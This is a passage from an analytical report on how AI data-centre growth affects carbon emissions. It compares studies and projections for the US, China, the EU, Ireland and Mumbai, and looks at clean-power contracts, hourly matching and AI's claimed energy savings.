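NC State's 28% and Carter and colleagues' 6% to 13% measure different things. NC State's researchers compared a future with data-centre growth to one without it. Carter and colleagues compared fast growth with slower growth, so their baseline already includes most of the emissions that NC State's researchers were trying to measure. One figure is also for 2030 and the other for 2035.

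A rough conversion brings the figures much closer together. In Carter and colleagues' baseline, data-centre demand nearly doubles between 2024 and 2030, adding about 220 TWh. The high case adds another 200 TWh, for a total of 420. At 0.6 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, that growth causes about 250 million tonnes a year. Power-sector emissions in the high case are about 1,250 million tonnes and would be about 1,000 million without data-centre growth, so the growth raises them by about 25%.

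The conversion assumes that every added megawatt-hour has the same effect, which is only approximately true. But it suggests that the two studies mostly agree about 2030. The 6% is far from the total effect of data centres.

### How much policy changes the result

Clemmer and colleagues estimate that, under current policies, data-centre growth adds 229 to 342 million tonnes of emissions in 2035. In this scenario, gas and coal supply more than 60% of data centres' electricity, and wind and solar supply nearly 40%. Coal generation declines until 2029 and then stays roughly flat, because the remaining plants generate more as others close.

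In a second modelled future, Congress restores the tax credits for clean energy. Gas and coal still supply nearly half of the electricity for data centres through 2032, but wind and solar supply 60% to 70% from 2035. A third future adds carbon limits on power plants and more power lines, and wind and solar supply 70% to 90%.

| Policies | Share of data centres' electricity from wind and solar, 2035–2050 | Change in all US power-plant emissions, 2026–2035 |
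|---|---|---|
| Current | Nearly 40% in 2035 | +1% |
| Tax credits restored | 60–70% | −33% |
| Tax credits, carbon limits and more power lines | 70–90% | −48% |

The policies change total emissions by much more than data centres do, but they have less effect on the emissions that data centres cause over the next few years. Clemmer and colleagues estimate that the added demand does $1.17 trillion of climate damage by 2035 under the strongest policies, only a quarter less than under current policies. New clean plants take time to open, and existing plants meet several years of new demand in the meantime.

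Errors in the model could make its estimates too high or too low. It leaves out the shortage and rising cost of gas turbines, so companies may build fewer gas plants than it projects. It also leaves out most of the Trump administration's efforts to slow wind and solar power, so companies may build less of those too. If gas, wind and solar all fall short, old coal plants would probably supply more electricity.

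The range of 229 to 342 million tonnes is also hard to compare with the IEA's projection that all the world's data centres will account for around 350 million tonnes in 2035. Growth in one country is unlikely to cause nearly all of that, so the IEA probably assigns data centres a share of emissions at something like an average rate. Its 350 million tonnes, divided by the 950 TWh or more that data centres are projected to use, comes to at most 0.37 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The IEA's figure therefore probably understates how much emissions would fall without data centres.

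These projections cover all data centres, not just AI. If AI accounts for two-thirds of the growth in the United States, the share the IEA expects worldwide, Clemmer and colleagues' range for AI alone would be about 150 to 230 million tonnes.

### A plan in which renewables meet the growth

*Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers* (Shao, Yu and Wong, 2025) reached a more hopeful result for PJM. It planned the grid and its data centres together over 15 years. In its high-demand case, renewable capacity, including batteries, grows from 21 GW to 389 GW by 2040 and powers most of the new computing. No new gas plants open, and coal plants close at 3 GW a year, the maximum rate the model allows.

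Much of this follows from the goals that Shao and colleagues set. Their model minimises carbon emissions as well as cost, and it doesn't allow new coal plants. It does allow new gas plants, but they explain that these would conflict with the decarbonisation goals. The plan also determines where data centres go, which in reality is up to their owners.

The study is good evidence that PJM could supply large data centres mostly with renewables if planners aimed for that, but poor evidence that this will happen. Developers are planning many new gas plants, and no authority in PJM can require companies to follow a 15-year plan of this kind.

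### Data centres that switch off at peak times

A data centre that cuts its consumption during the few hours of highest demand doesn't raise the peak, so in principle it can connect without a new power plant. In September 2026 Google, Nvidia and other companies launched the AI Energy Management Alliance to promote such connections. The alliance claims that flexible data centres could add about 100 GW to the existing US grid.

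Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, added 10 to 150 GW of constant demand to a model of 16 US regions and ran it twice at each level. In one run, the grid could use only the power plants that existed in 2024, and data centres had to cut their consumption when supply ran short. In the other, companies could build new plants.

With 50 GW of new demand and no new plants, data centres had to cut their electricity use by less than 0.1% over the year. But in 14 of the 16 regions, they had to cut it by more than 90% in at least one hour. Few companies would accept such a cut without backup power on site. An operating AI data centre has cut its use by only 25%, for three hours.

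A data centre that switches off for 20 hours a year can avoid adding to peak demand, but it still needs electricity for the other 8,740 hours. If no new plants are built, that electricity comes from running old coal plants and inefficient gas plants more. Johnson and colleagues found that emissions per added megawatt-hour were up to 24% lower when companies could build new plants, mainly because efficient new gas plants were used ahead of coal. In both cases, the added electricity caused more emissions per megawatt-hour than the grid average.

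Reducing Shi and Yan's short-run rate for PJM by 24% gives about 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. That is higher than the long-run rate implied by Carter and colleagues' study, probably because the plants added in Johnson and colleagues' model were mostly gas once the new demand passed 50 GW.

Emissions also depend heavily on location. Companies have announced about 13 GW of new data-centre demand for 2030 in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia. Johnson and colleagues estimate that, without new power plants, this demand would add about 70 million tonnes a year to the region's emissions. That is at least 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour, excluding emissions from the electricity the region would have to import.

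Exhaust from data centres' backup generators worries nearby residents and can harm local air quality. The generators' effect on the climate would be small if they ran only when the grid was short of power. If they supplied 0.1% of the electricity for 50 GW of demand, they would generate about 0.4 TWh a year. Even at a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, that would emit 0.4 million tonnes, compared with hundreds of millions from the plants supplying the rest.

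Flexibility could cut emissions if data centres used it to avoid the dirtiest hours as well as the busiest. Cote and Sun simulated eight data centres in western cities that could each move up to 20% of their consumption to another hour or another city on the same day. When the data centres followed marginal emissions rates, they achieved 89% to 92% of the predicted cut in emissions. When they followed electricity prices instead, emissions rose slightly because computing moved from Los Angeles and Reno to Salt Lake City and Denver, where coal made electricity cheaper.

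### Power plants at the data centre

Some developers build their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The IEA projects 15 to 27 GW of this on-site generation by 2030, but the range is uncertain, partly because only about a fifth of the US projects have started clearing land or building. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, so these developers may have to wait for turbines instead.

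A data centre with its own power plant needs spare generating units in case one breaks down. The IEA estimates that developers have to build 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses. If the 15 to 27 GW refers to the plants' capacity, the plants would supply about 9 to 21 GW on average. Efficient gas plants emit about 0.38 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and simpler turbines, which are quicker to install, emit about 0.57. In total, the plants would emit roughly 30 to 100 million tonnes a year. These figures leave out methane, another greenhouse gas, which leaks from gas wells and pipelines.

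An efficient on-site plant could emit less than the grid in its first years. At 0.38 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it would emit 0.67 million tonnes a year to supply 200 MW, while taking the same electricity from PJM now would cause 0.9 to 1.2 million. This advantage shrinks as the grid gets cleaner. If the grid's marginal rate fell steadily from 0.65 to 0.2 tonnes over 15 years and then stayed there, the on-site plant's annual emissions would be higher than the grid's after nine years. Over a 30-year life, the plant would emit 20 million tonnes, compared with about 16 million from the grid. A simple turbine at 0.57 tonnes would emit 30 million.

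Analysts call this risk lock-in. The usual explanation is that once a company has paid for a plant, it will run it whenever the fuel costs less than buying electricity elsewhere. That effect may be fairly weak for gas, because construction is a small part of the total cost. In the data Shao and colleagues used, building a gas plant costs about $921,000 per megawatt. Spread over 30 years at a 4% discount rate, that is about $6 per megawatt-hour, compared with about $40 to run the plant. Turbine prices have risen recently, which makes construction a larger share, but fuel is still most of the cost.

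An on-site gas plant can lock in emissions more firmly if the data centre has no grid connection, because the owner can't buy cheaper or cleaner electricity as it becomes available. Replacing the plant's constant output with solar panels and batteries on the same site would take a lot of land. The IEA says most data-centre companies would prefer to use the grid, so some of these plants may run for only a few years and then become backup. An on-site plant could emit 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide or 20 million over its life, depending largely on when the data centre gets a grid connection and whether its owner then turns the plant down.

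## How the effect differs outside the United States

The United States has most of the world's AI-focused data centres, but the harm from an additional terawatt-hour of demand varies by country. It depends mainly on what the local power plants burn and whether a law caps their total emissions.

### A worldwide count

Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres from public documents such as permits, grid records and company announcements. Owners rarely disclose what a site's computers do, so the researchers inferred which sites serve AI. They found direct evidence for 181, then trained a machine-learning model to recognise similar sites from features such as power capacity, cooling and power draw per server rack. They treated sites without evidence as unknown and counted borderline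 sites only in part.

The emissions figures below come from multiplying each site's estimated electricity use by the average emissions rate of the local grid, or of the site's own power plant if it had one. In 2024, AI-focused data centres used 57 TWh and emitted 20.4 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. Under current policies, they would use about 250 TWh and emit 68.7 million tonnes in 2030. If grids instead followed a path to net-zero by 2050, the data centres would emit 48.3 million tonnes in 2030, reducing the growth in emissions since 2024 by about 40%.

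American developers are building their own gas plants. Xie and colleagues project that on-site plants will supply 20% of the electricity for US AI-focused data centres in 2030, mostly from simple gas turbines, which don't get cleaner when the grid does. On the net-zero path, using these plants instead of the grid adds about 17 million tonnes of emissions a year, more than AI-focused data centres in all other countries emit together. Xie and colleagues assume that the plants keep running even after a grid connection becomes available, so their projection could be too high.

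The IEA projects about 350 million tonnes of emissions, five times Xie and colleagues' 68.7 million, mainly because it counts all data centres and uses a later year, 2035. Xie and colleagues' figures imply 0.27 tonnes per megawatt-hour. At that rate, the 950 TWh that the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030 would produce about 260 million tonnes, and five more years of growth could account for the rest.

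The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use around 465 TWh in 2030, nearly twice Xie and colleagues' estimate. Xie and colleagues can count only the sites and expansion plans that appear in public documents, whereas the IEA starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship, which includes servers at sites missing from those documents. The 68.7 million figure is therefore probably too low. Its published range, 61 to 74 million, is also too narrow, because it leaves out the chance that the researchers missed sites or misjudged how fast grids will get cleaner.

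Both figures assign data centres a share of their grids' emissions, which differs from the emissions the centres add. The inventory is more useful for comparing countries.

| Country | AI-focused data centres' electricity use, 2030 relative to 2024 | Their emissions, 2030 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 28 times | 21 times |
| India | 9.7 times | 7.5 times |
| Malaysia | 8.1 times | 6.4 times |
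| United States | 4.7 times | 3.5 times |
| Netherlands | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| Singapore | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Under current policies, emissions from AI-focused data centres fall in only 6 of the 80 countries and US states that Xie and colleagues compared. Britain's grow fastest in the table but remain small, at 0.7 million tonnes in 2030 from 8.1 TWh of electricity. The figure is low partly because it uses an average emission rate, which understates emissions from added demand on a grid with a lot of wind power. If efficient gas plants supplied all of that electricity, they would emit about 3 million tonnes. Britain closed its last coal plant in 2024, so any delay in its fossil-fuel phase-out would affect gas plants.

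### China

China gets more than half of its electricity from coal, but in 2024 it added more wind and solar capacity than the rest of the world combined. Xie and colleagues estimate that China's AI-focused data centres will use 15.2 TWh in 2030 and emit 7 million tonnes, 2.6 times as much as in 2024. The 15.2 TWh is a tiny part of Chinese electricity demand, which the IEA's forecasts imply will grow by roughly 2,500 TWh between 2025 and 2030. Even if the estimate covers only a tenth of the country's AI-focused data centres, their total use would equal only about 6% of that growth.

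Data centres raise emissions even where renewables are growing fast, because they use clean power that could have replaced coal. If they add 10 TWh of demand in a year when coal generation is falling, the fall is 10 TWh smaller, which adds about 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is roughly twice the amount calculated from China's average emissions rate.

That calculation assumes that companies would have built the same wind and solar farms anyway and that the grid could use all their output, but neither is quite true. Since 2022 the government has encouraged companies to put data centres in western provinces, where wind and solar farms sometimes have to cut their output because local demand is too low. A data centre there would run partly on electricity that would otherwise be wasted, though it would still need coal on a windless night. But rising demand also gives provincial governments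 a reason to approve new coal plants, which can run for decades.

China has no national schedule of plant closures like the one the EIA compiles from reports by American plant owners, but its government has promised to start reducing coal use between 2026 and 2030. If AI delayed that reduction, the delay would appear as a later or slower fall in coal use rather than as missed closing dates. Factories, air conditioning and electric cars will affect the timing much more than AI will.

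### Europe's emissions cap

Power plants and large factories in the European Union need an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments cap emissions by issuing a limited number of allowances each year, which companies can trade. Under rules adopted in 2023, the cap shrinks by 4.3% a year, and by 4.4% a year from 2028.

Some economists argue that under such a cap, extra electricity demand can't raise total emissions. Suppose the cap is 1,000 million tonnes and companies use every allowance. If new data centres make gas plants run more and emit an extra 10 million tonnes, the plants' owners have to buy 10 million more allowances. The price rises until other companies find it cheaper to sell allowances and emit less. A cement works might install a better kiln, or a barely profitable coal plant might close earlier than it otherwise would have. Total emissions stay at 1,000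 million tonnes, but staying under the cap becomes more expensive.

Under Europe's emissions cap, pushing emissions down in one place makes them rise in another, and the reverse. This is called the waterbed effect, and it is a good reason to doubt estimates that multiply European data centres' electricity use by an emissions rate. For example, when Xie and colleagues project that emissions from Dutch AI-focused data centres will rise by 19%, they don't subtract the cuts that the cap would force elsewhere.

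But the cap doesn't fix total emissions as firmly as the example suggests. When companies hold many unused allowances, the system moves some of them into a reserve, and under the 2023 rules it cancels whatever the reserve holds above a limit. When data centres increase the use of allowances, fewer are left to cancel. If the system would have cancelled 4 million of the 10 million allowances in the example, the data centres raise total emissions over time by 4 million tonnes.

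A higher carbon price can push some factory production out of Europe to countries without an emissions cap. Europe's cap also doesn't cover methane leaks from the gas supply.

The largest weakness of the waterbed argument is political, because governments set the cap and can loosen it if allowances become too expensive for industry or households. The argument is fairly strong for a single data centre, which wouldn't move the price enough to matter, but weaker for a boom across the continent, which could raise the price enough to make governments reconsider the cap.

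### Ireland

Irish data centres used 7,663 GWh in 2025, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. That was 23% of the country's metered electricity, up from 5% in 2015. Data centres accounted for 77% of the growth in consumption over those ten years. Most of this growth had little to do with the AI boom, since data centres were already using more than two-thirds as much electricity in 2022 as they did in 2025.

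Ireland stopped burning coal in June 2025, earlier than planned, when the state-owned power company ESB ended coal generation at Moneypoint, the country's only coal plant (ESB, 2025). The plant was expected to close in 2025, but according to the Government of Ireland, a contract keeps it open until 2029, burning heavy fuel oil. The government also has about 650 MW of temporary generators at four sites. The policy dates from 2021, when the government decided to keep existing coal, oil and biomass plants until developers had built replacements (Oireachtas, 2023).

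Ireland has postponed one fossil-fuel closure, but officials don't give data centres as the main reason. The *All-Island Resource Adequacy Assessment 2026–2035*, by EirGrid and SONI, the grid operators for Ireland and Northern Ireland, attributes the expected shortage of capacity from 2026 to 2028 to old plants leaving the market, delays to new ones and the late arrival of a power cable from France. It describes data centres and other new technology sites as a "key driver" of demand. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports that EirGrid also expects electric vehicles and heat pumps to add to demand. The assessment states that Moneypoint and the temporary generators are "not intended to be available to meet growing and enduring demand".

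Data centres seem to have mattered more than this implies. EirGrid puts the 2026 shortfall at 1,010 MW in its more optimistic assessment and 1,420 MW in the one it considers more prudent. Data centres use power fairly steadily, and their average demand has grown by about 530 MW since 2020. Without that growth, the smaller shortfall would be about half as large. But with flatter demand, Ireland might also have built fewer new plants, so it might still have been unable to close Moneypoint on time.

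Keeping the Moneypoint power station open probably adds little carbon dioxide, because it runs only when the grid is short of capacity. The gas plants that run every day matter more. If efficient gas plants supplied all of the growth in data centres' consumption since 2020, they would emit about 1.8 million tonnes a year. In *Ireland to miss climate targets*, Costa (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee heard in October that data centres were "cannibalising" renewable energy. Missing Ireland's national target may not raise European emissions, because under the EU cap companies in other countries may have to cut theirs, but it does mean that Ireland is relying on those companies.

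Ireland also lost a tenth of its renewable electricity to grid constraints in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Tenth of Irish renewable electricity lost in 2025 due to grid constraints* (2026). Almost all of the contracted data-centre growth is around Dublin, so it won't use much of the spare wind power if that power is stuck elsewhere.

Irish regulators set strict conditions in 2021 that in practice nearly stopped new data centre connections, according to the law firm William Fry's briefing *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*. The policy that replaced them in December 2025 is more permissive. Its criteria for large new data centres include on-site or nearby generation that can run on demand, and new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of their annual use, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026).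 The on-demand generation could easily be gas-fired.

The new rules also do not cover much of the coming growth. Data centres and other technology sites already hold contracts for roughly 2,400 MW, almost all signed before the 2021 conditions, while data centres used an average of about 875 MW in 2025. A parliamentary committee heard in September that data centres could use about 35% of Ireland's electricity by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026).

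### Mumbai's coal plants

In 2023, India asked utilities not to retire coal plants until at least 2030 because of rising electricity demand, according to The News Minute's *Are India's net zero targets and AI ambitions on a collision course?*. Economic growth and air conditioning would have raised demand even without data centres, so the request is weak evidence of AI's effect on coal closures.

In Mumbai, Tata's Trombay coal plant and Adani's Dahanu plant were due to close in 2024, but both were allowed to stay open. In *Dirty Energy Empire*, an investigation with the news organisation SourceMaterial, Sushmita (2025) blames data centres more than anything else for the city's continued reliance on coal, and reports that they were the biggest factor Tata cited when it argued for an extension.

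The Maharashtra Electricity Regulatory Commission's *Order in Case No 39 of 2023* (2023) gives a different reason for keeping Trombay running. It extended the plant's contracts to March 2029 because the power lines into Mumbai couldn't carry enough electricity to replace it. Peak demand had reached 4,108 MW in June 2023. The lines could bring in 2,522 MW at most, and congestion further out reduced that to 1,905 MW. Tata's distribution company objected that the grid operator had recently brought in about 3,000 MW, but even that would have left the city more than 1,100 MW short without its local plants.

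Data centres are the largest of the expected new loads listed in the case, at 200 MW out of 610 MW. But the list comes from Tata's distribution company, which had asked to stop buying from Trombay and look for cheaper electricity. The commission accepted the company's sales forecast without checking it. Tata's generating company wanted a ten-year extension, arguing that it needed that long to recover about 9 billion rupees of spending on old equipment. Mumbai would have been short of power in 2023 even without the 200 MW.

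The claim fits Adani better. Tech Policy Press' *Mumbai's data center dreams run on coal and inequality* reports that Adani's distribution company projected 354 MW of new demand from proposed data centres when it asked to use the Dahanu plant. Sushmita reports that Adani expected "most" new demand to come from data centres. The commission extended that plant's contract too, according to Mercom India. The company's forecast doesn't establish why the regulator granted the request, but data centres were clearly part of Adani's argument.

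The effect on carbon dioxide emissions is probably smaller than the size of the plants suggests. If Trombay closed and new lines replaced it, much of Mumbai's electricity would come from coal plants elsewhere in India. People living near Trombay would gain the most from its closure, because they breathe its pollution.

Data centres could matter more when the contracts end in 2029. Planned lines would raise Mumbai's import capacity to 4,415 MW, but the order cites a government forecast of 5,452 MW peak demand by 2031–32, so the city would still need local plants or more lines. In December 2025 the commission approved work to keep Trombay's 500 MW coal unit reliable during the extension, according to Tata Power's *Half Yearly Status of Capital Expenditure Schemes*. A Tata Power representative told reporters in June 2026 that the company would re-evaluate its strategy after 2029, while keeping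 some generation in the city (New Kerala, 2026).

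## Whether clean-power purchases and AI's uses offset its emissions

Clean-power purchases offset some of the emissions from data centres' electricity, though less than company accounts suggest. The energy that AI saves elsewhere could offset all of them, but most of those savings haven't happened yet, and faster economic growth could use them up.

### How a clean-power contract works

Suppose a developer wants to build a wind farm but can't borrow enough because nobody knows what electricity will sell for in ten years. A technology company promises the developer $45 for every megawatt-hour for 15 years. In a common version of this contract, the wind farm sells its electricity on the open market and the two sides settle the difference. When the market price is $30, the company pays the developer $15, and when it is $60, the developer pays the company $15. The developer's income is steady,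 so a bank will lend. The company's data centre may be hundreds of kilometres away, and it still runs on whatever its own grid supplies.

The wind farm also earns a certificate for each megawatt-hour, which usually goes to the technology company. Under the "market-based" method of reporting emissions, the company can then count that much of its electricity as carbon-free. Plant owners can also sell certificates separately from the electricity. A certificate from a 50-year-old hydroelectric dam lowers the buyer's reported emissions, but the dam would have run anyway.

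Microsoft stopped counting short-term certificates of this kind in February 2025. Its reported emissions from purchased electricity then rose 945% in a year, while its electricity use rose 24%, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026). The table uses data from Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026).

| Microsoft | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
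|---|---|---|
| Electricity used (TWh) | 29.8 | 37.0 |
| Emissions from that electricity at grid-average rates (million tonnes) | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| The same emissions after contracts and certificates (million tonnes) | 0.26 | 2.71 |
| Total reported emissions, including suppliers (million tonnes) | 16.2 | 20.3 |

Most of the 945% rise comes from a change in accounting. At grid-average rates, emissions from Microsoft's electricity rose by 21%. Its total reported emissions rose by 25%. If it had used grid-average rates in both years, the total would have started much higher and risen by 14%. Microsoft's *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026) says the company paused the certificates to prioritise investments that "bring net new power to grids".

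The new figures are more realistic than the old ones, but some are still far below emissions calculated at grid-average rates. For North America, Microsoft reports 1,232 tonnes after contracts and certificates, compared with 6.3 million tonnes by the grid-average method.

### Whether a contract adds a new plant

A clean-power contract offsets emissions only if it leads to a plant that otherwise wouldn't exist or keeps open one that would have closed, a condition analysts call additionality. Nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on what would have happened without the contract.

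Microsoft's accounts show that contracts and other long-term purchases covered 34.5 of the 37.0 TWh it used in the year to June 2025. Suppose that each megawatt-hour of demand adds 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that each megawatt-hour from an additional clean plant, one that would not have been built without the purchase, saves 0.6 tonnes. Microsoft's electricity then adds about 1.5 million tonnes a year if all the contracted plants are additional, 12 million if half are, and 22 million if none are.

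Microsoft also reports that 100% of its electricity is renewable, but that figure includes the renewable share of each local grid's ordinary supply, which Microsoft did nothing to create. Its own purchases covered 93%.

Some purchases are very likely to be additional, meaning that the clean power would not have been built without them. For example, Google bought a renewable energy developer for $4.75 billion, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). Contracts for new kinds of reactors or geothermal plants are also likely to be additional, since few other buyers would pay the price.

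Ordinary wind and solar contracts are harder to judge. Carter and colleagues report that corporate buyers of all kinds contracted about 130 GW of clean power in the US between 2014 and 2025, equivalent to at least 4% of the country's generation. They think some of the new clean plants in their projections will exist because data-centre companies paid for them. But their model suggests that developers can't add much more supply before 2030. If so, a contract signed today may mostly affect who buys a wind farm's output, and have little effect on how many wind farms open this decade. It could have a much larger effect in the 2030s.

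Clean-power purchases also offset less when the contracted capacity is not yet running. Microsoft has signed agreements for up to 40 GW of renewable capacity, of which 19 GW is running (Oladimeji, 2026, *Microsoft Reports 25% Rise in CO₂ Emissions Amid Data Center Expansion*). S&P Global (2026) finds that about half of the company's contracted carbon-free capacity is still in planning, which prolongs its reliance on fossil-fuel plants.

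Even if the largest cloud companies' clean-power contracts worked perfectly, they would not cover all new data-centre demand. Carter and colleagues cite an estimate that these companies will account for only about half of the growth in US data-centre demand through 2028. Many of the other owners have made no comparable promises.

### Matching by the year and by the hour

Google's chief sustainability officer, Kate Brandt, writes in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026) that in each of the past nine years the company has bought as much renewable electricity as it used. Google also measures how much of its electricity is carbon-free hour by hour on the same grid, and that share was only about 65% in 2025.

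The example of a solar farm shows why the two numbers differ. A data centre that draws a constant 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh a day. Its owner pays for a new solar farm that produces 300 MW for eight hours a day, which is also 2,400 MWh, so purchases match use over the day and the year. But the solar farm supplies the data centre only during those eight hours, which covers a third of its consumption. The data centre takes 1,600 MWh from the grid during the other sixteen hours, and the solar farm sends a surplus of 1,600 MWh to the grid during its eight.

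Whether these two flows cancel out depends on which power plants change their output in response. The table uses assumed emission rates of 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for gas and 0.9 for coal.

| Midday: plant that runs less | Night: plant that runs more | Net change in emissions (tonnes a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | Gas | 0 |
| Gas | Coal | +800 |
| None, because the grid already has too much solar power | Gas | +640 |
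| Coal | Gas | −800 |

Yearly matching can therefore cancel all of a data centre's emissions, or more, on a grid with little solar power and a lot of coal. It works badly on a grid that is already full of solar power at noon. As more solar farms open, the case in the third row becomes more common, so yearly matching will tend to become less effective.

Matching by the hour avoids that problem, because the owner must also find clean power for the night, from batteries, wind, nuclear or geothermal plants. But a company could match every hour by buying power from an old hydroelectric dam, which would not cut emissions. A new solar farm that replaces coal would cut them, even though it covers only a third of the hours.

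Google's 2025 results look worse in its hourly figures than in its yearly ones. Its reported emissions from purchased electricity fell by 3% while its electricity use rose by 37%, according to ESG Dive. But its hourly carbon-free share was 66% in 2024 and 65% in 2025, so the electricity not covered hour by hour rose by about 41%, from 34 units to 48 for every 100 units Google used in 2024. Keeping the share nearly level as demand grew took a record 12 GW of new contracts.

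According to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*, in 2025 Google began using certificates that allow hourly matching, in line with a proposed change to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard most companies follow to report emissions.

### Emissions that contracts don't reach

Total emissions, including those from suppliers, have risen at all four of the largest clean-power buyers, according to the companies' own figures compiled in *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises* (Cruz, 2026).

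| Company | Latest total (million tonnes) | Change since the starting year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.9 (2025) | +58% since 2019 |
| Microsoft | 20.3 (year to June 2025) | +58% since 2020 |
| Google | 14.5 (2025) | +81% since 2019 |
| Meta | 8.2 (2024) | +60% since 2020 |

These totals are a rough guide to AI's effect. Amazon's includes warehouses and deliveries. Google's leaves out about 4.4 million tonnes that the standard method would count, according to Cruz. Barrett (2026) reports in *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* that Meta is reconsidering the goal as AI raises its emissions.

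Much of the recent increase in emissions comes from making chips, servers and buildings. Google's total rose by 18% in 2025, its largest annual increase, mainly because of AI hardware manufacturing, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Its supply-chain emissions rose by 25%, which Brandt attributes partly to Asian suppliers whose grids have little clean power. At Microsoft, emissions from buildings and equipment rose by 44% in a year, to 9.0 million tonnes. A wind farm in Texas doesn't reduce emissions from the power used by a chip factory in Taiwan, so companies would also need to buy clean power for their suppliers.

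Brandt also estimates that efficient hardware, efficient software and clean power avoided 58 million tonnes of Google's emissions in 2025, and that the company's footprint would otherwise have been five times larger. The efficiency part is doubtful because Google would have run far fewer AI tasks if each still needed as much energy as it did a few years ago.

### The energy that AI could save

The IEA thinks AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy use. In an earlier report, the agency estimated that AI could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, according to the literature survey in Ye and colleagues' paper. It projects that all data centres will emit 350 million tonnes that year, so companies would need to achieve a quarter of the potential cut to cancel those emissions. The projection uses average grid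 emission rates, which may understate what data centres add. If they add twice as much, companies would need to achieve half of the potential cut.

The savings come from routine uses of AI, such as continuously adjusting a furnace or cooling system, predicting when a transformer will fail, or fitting more power through existing lines. The IEA estimates that such optimisation could lower energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points in energy-intensive industries, which is a lot for businesses with thin profits.

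So companies have a reason to adopt these tools, but adoption is slow. Energy companies told the IEA that, besides the lack of digital skills, scattered data and worries about privacy and cybersecurity hold them back. Much of the world's equipment also isn't connected, so a model can't optimise it. Open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, and policies to encourage AI in the energy sector cover less than half of energy demand.

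The rebound effect would also cancel some of the savings. Suppose AI cuts the energy a steelworks needs per tonne by 10%. Its costs fall, so it lowers its price and sells 4% more steel. Its total energy use then falls by 6.4%, not 10%.

### An estimate of 3 to 5 billion tonnes

The best-known academic estimate is more optimistic than the IEA's. In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), from the London School of Economics and the advisory firm Systemiq, calculated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in just three sectors. They compared this with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of added emissions from data centres and concluded that the cuts would more than offset the increase.

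| Sector | Assumed effect of AI by 2035 | Cut in emissions (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Solar and wind plants produce up to 20% more | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Substitutes win 18–50% of the market, up from 8–14% | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars | More people share vehicles, and electric cars get cheaper | 0.5–0.6 |

Stern and colleagues estimated how quickly people would adopt a product by rating its price, appeal and ease of access in 2035, with and without AI, on a five-step scale. They then converted the ratings into market shares using curves based on how earlier technologies spread. The estimated effect of AI on adoption therefore depends on the researchers' judgement of how far AI would move each rating, which others can't easily check because the data are not public.

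The estimate for meat and dairy is the least reliable, and it accounts for more than half of the highest total. It depends on AI finding proteins that make substitutes taste better and, in the highest case, cost no more than any meat or dairy product. The science is plausible because AI has become very good at predicting protein structures, but it is much less plausible that people could be persuaded to replace up to half of their meat and dairy within about ten years.

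The electricity estimate also looks too high. AI can't increase the available sunlight or wind, so most of the gain would have to come from using power that grids now waste or from running turbines better. To produce 20% more by avoiding waste alone, solar and wind plants would have to be losing a sixth of their potential output. Ireland, which has an unusually constrained grid, lost a tenth of its renewable electricity in 2025, and preventing much of that loss would require new power lines, which software can't replace.

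Stern and colleagues' comparison is partly biased against their own conclusion. They assumed that grids in 2035 would emit as much per megawatt-hour as in 2022, so their estimate for data centres is probably too high. Even their lowest estimate is above the IEA's 350 million tonnes. They also considered only the AI that existed when they wrote, which has improved a lot since. If better AI speeds up research into batteries or solar cells, the savings could be larger than they calculated.

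### Which AI saves the energy

Estimates like these also treat AI as a single technology. Stern and colleagues' examples include wind forecasting that Google DeepMind published in 2019 and thermostats that learn a household's habits. Google makes a similar claim about its own products. Brandt reports that nine of them helped other people cut emissions by about 41 million tonnes in 2025, nearly three times Google's own emissions. None of the nine is a chatbot or a general-purpose agent, and they include thermostats, fuel-saving routes in Google Maps, better-timed traffic lights and Waymo's self-driving taxis.

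Most of these tools need little computing compared with the systems that new data centres serve. If companies had built half as many AI data centres, drivers would still have had fuel-saving routes. So the savings are a poor argument for the data-centre boom, except where they depend on the largest models, as some scientific research now does. The emissions of the additional data centres should be compared with the savings that only those data centres make possible, but neither Stern and colleagues nor the IEA makes that comparison.

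Nearly all of these estimates leave out the ways AI could raise emissions. Stern and colleagues say they did not consider rebound effects or the use of AI in "emission-intensive activities". Oil and gas companies use AI to find deposits, place wells and keep equipment running, which makes production cheaper. Burning oil and gas emits about 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year worldwide. If cheaper production raised consumption by 1%, it would add about 200 million tonnes a year, more than half the emissions the IEA projects for all data centres in 2035.

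The 1% is only an illustration. The real effect could be smaller because extra oil from one company partly replaces oil from another. But an estimate that includes AI's help to wind farms but omits its help to oil fields will be too favourable to AI.

### Growth could use up the savings

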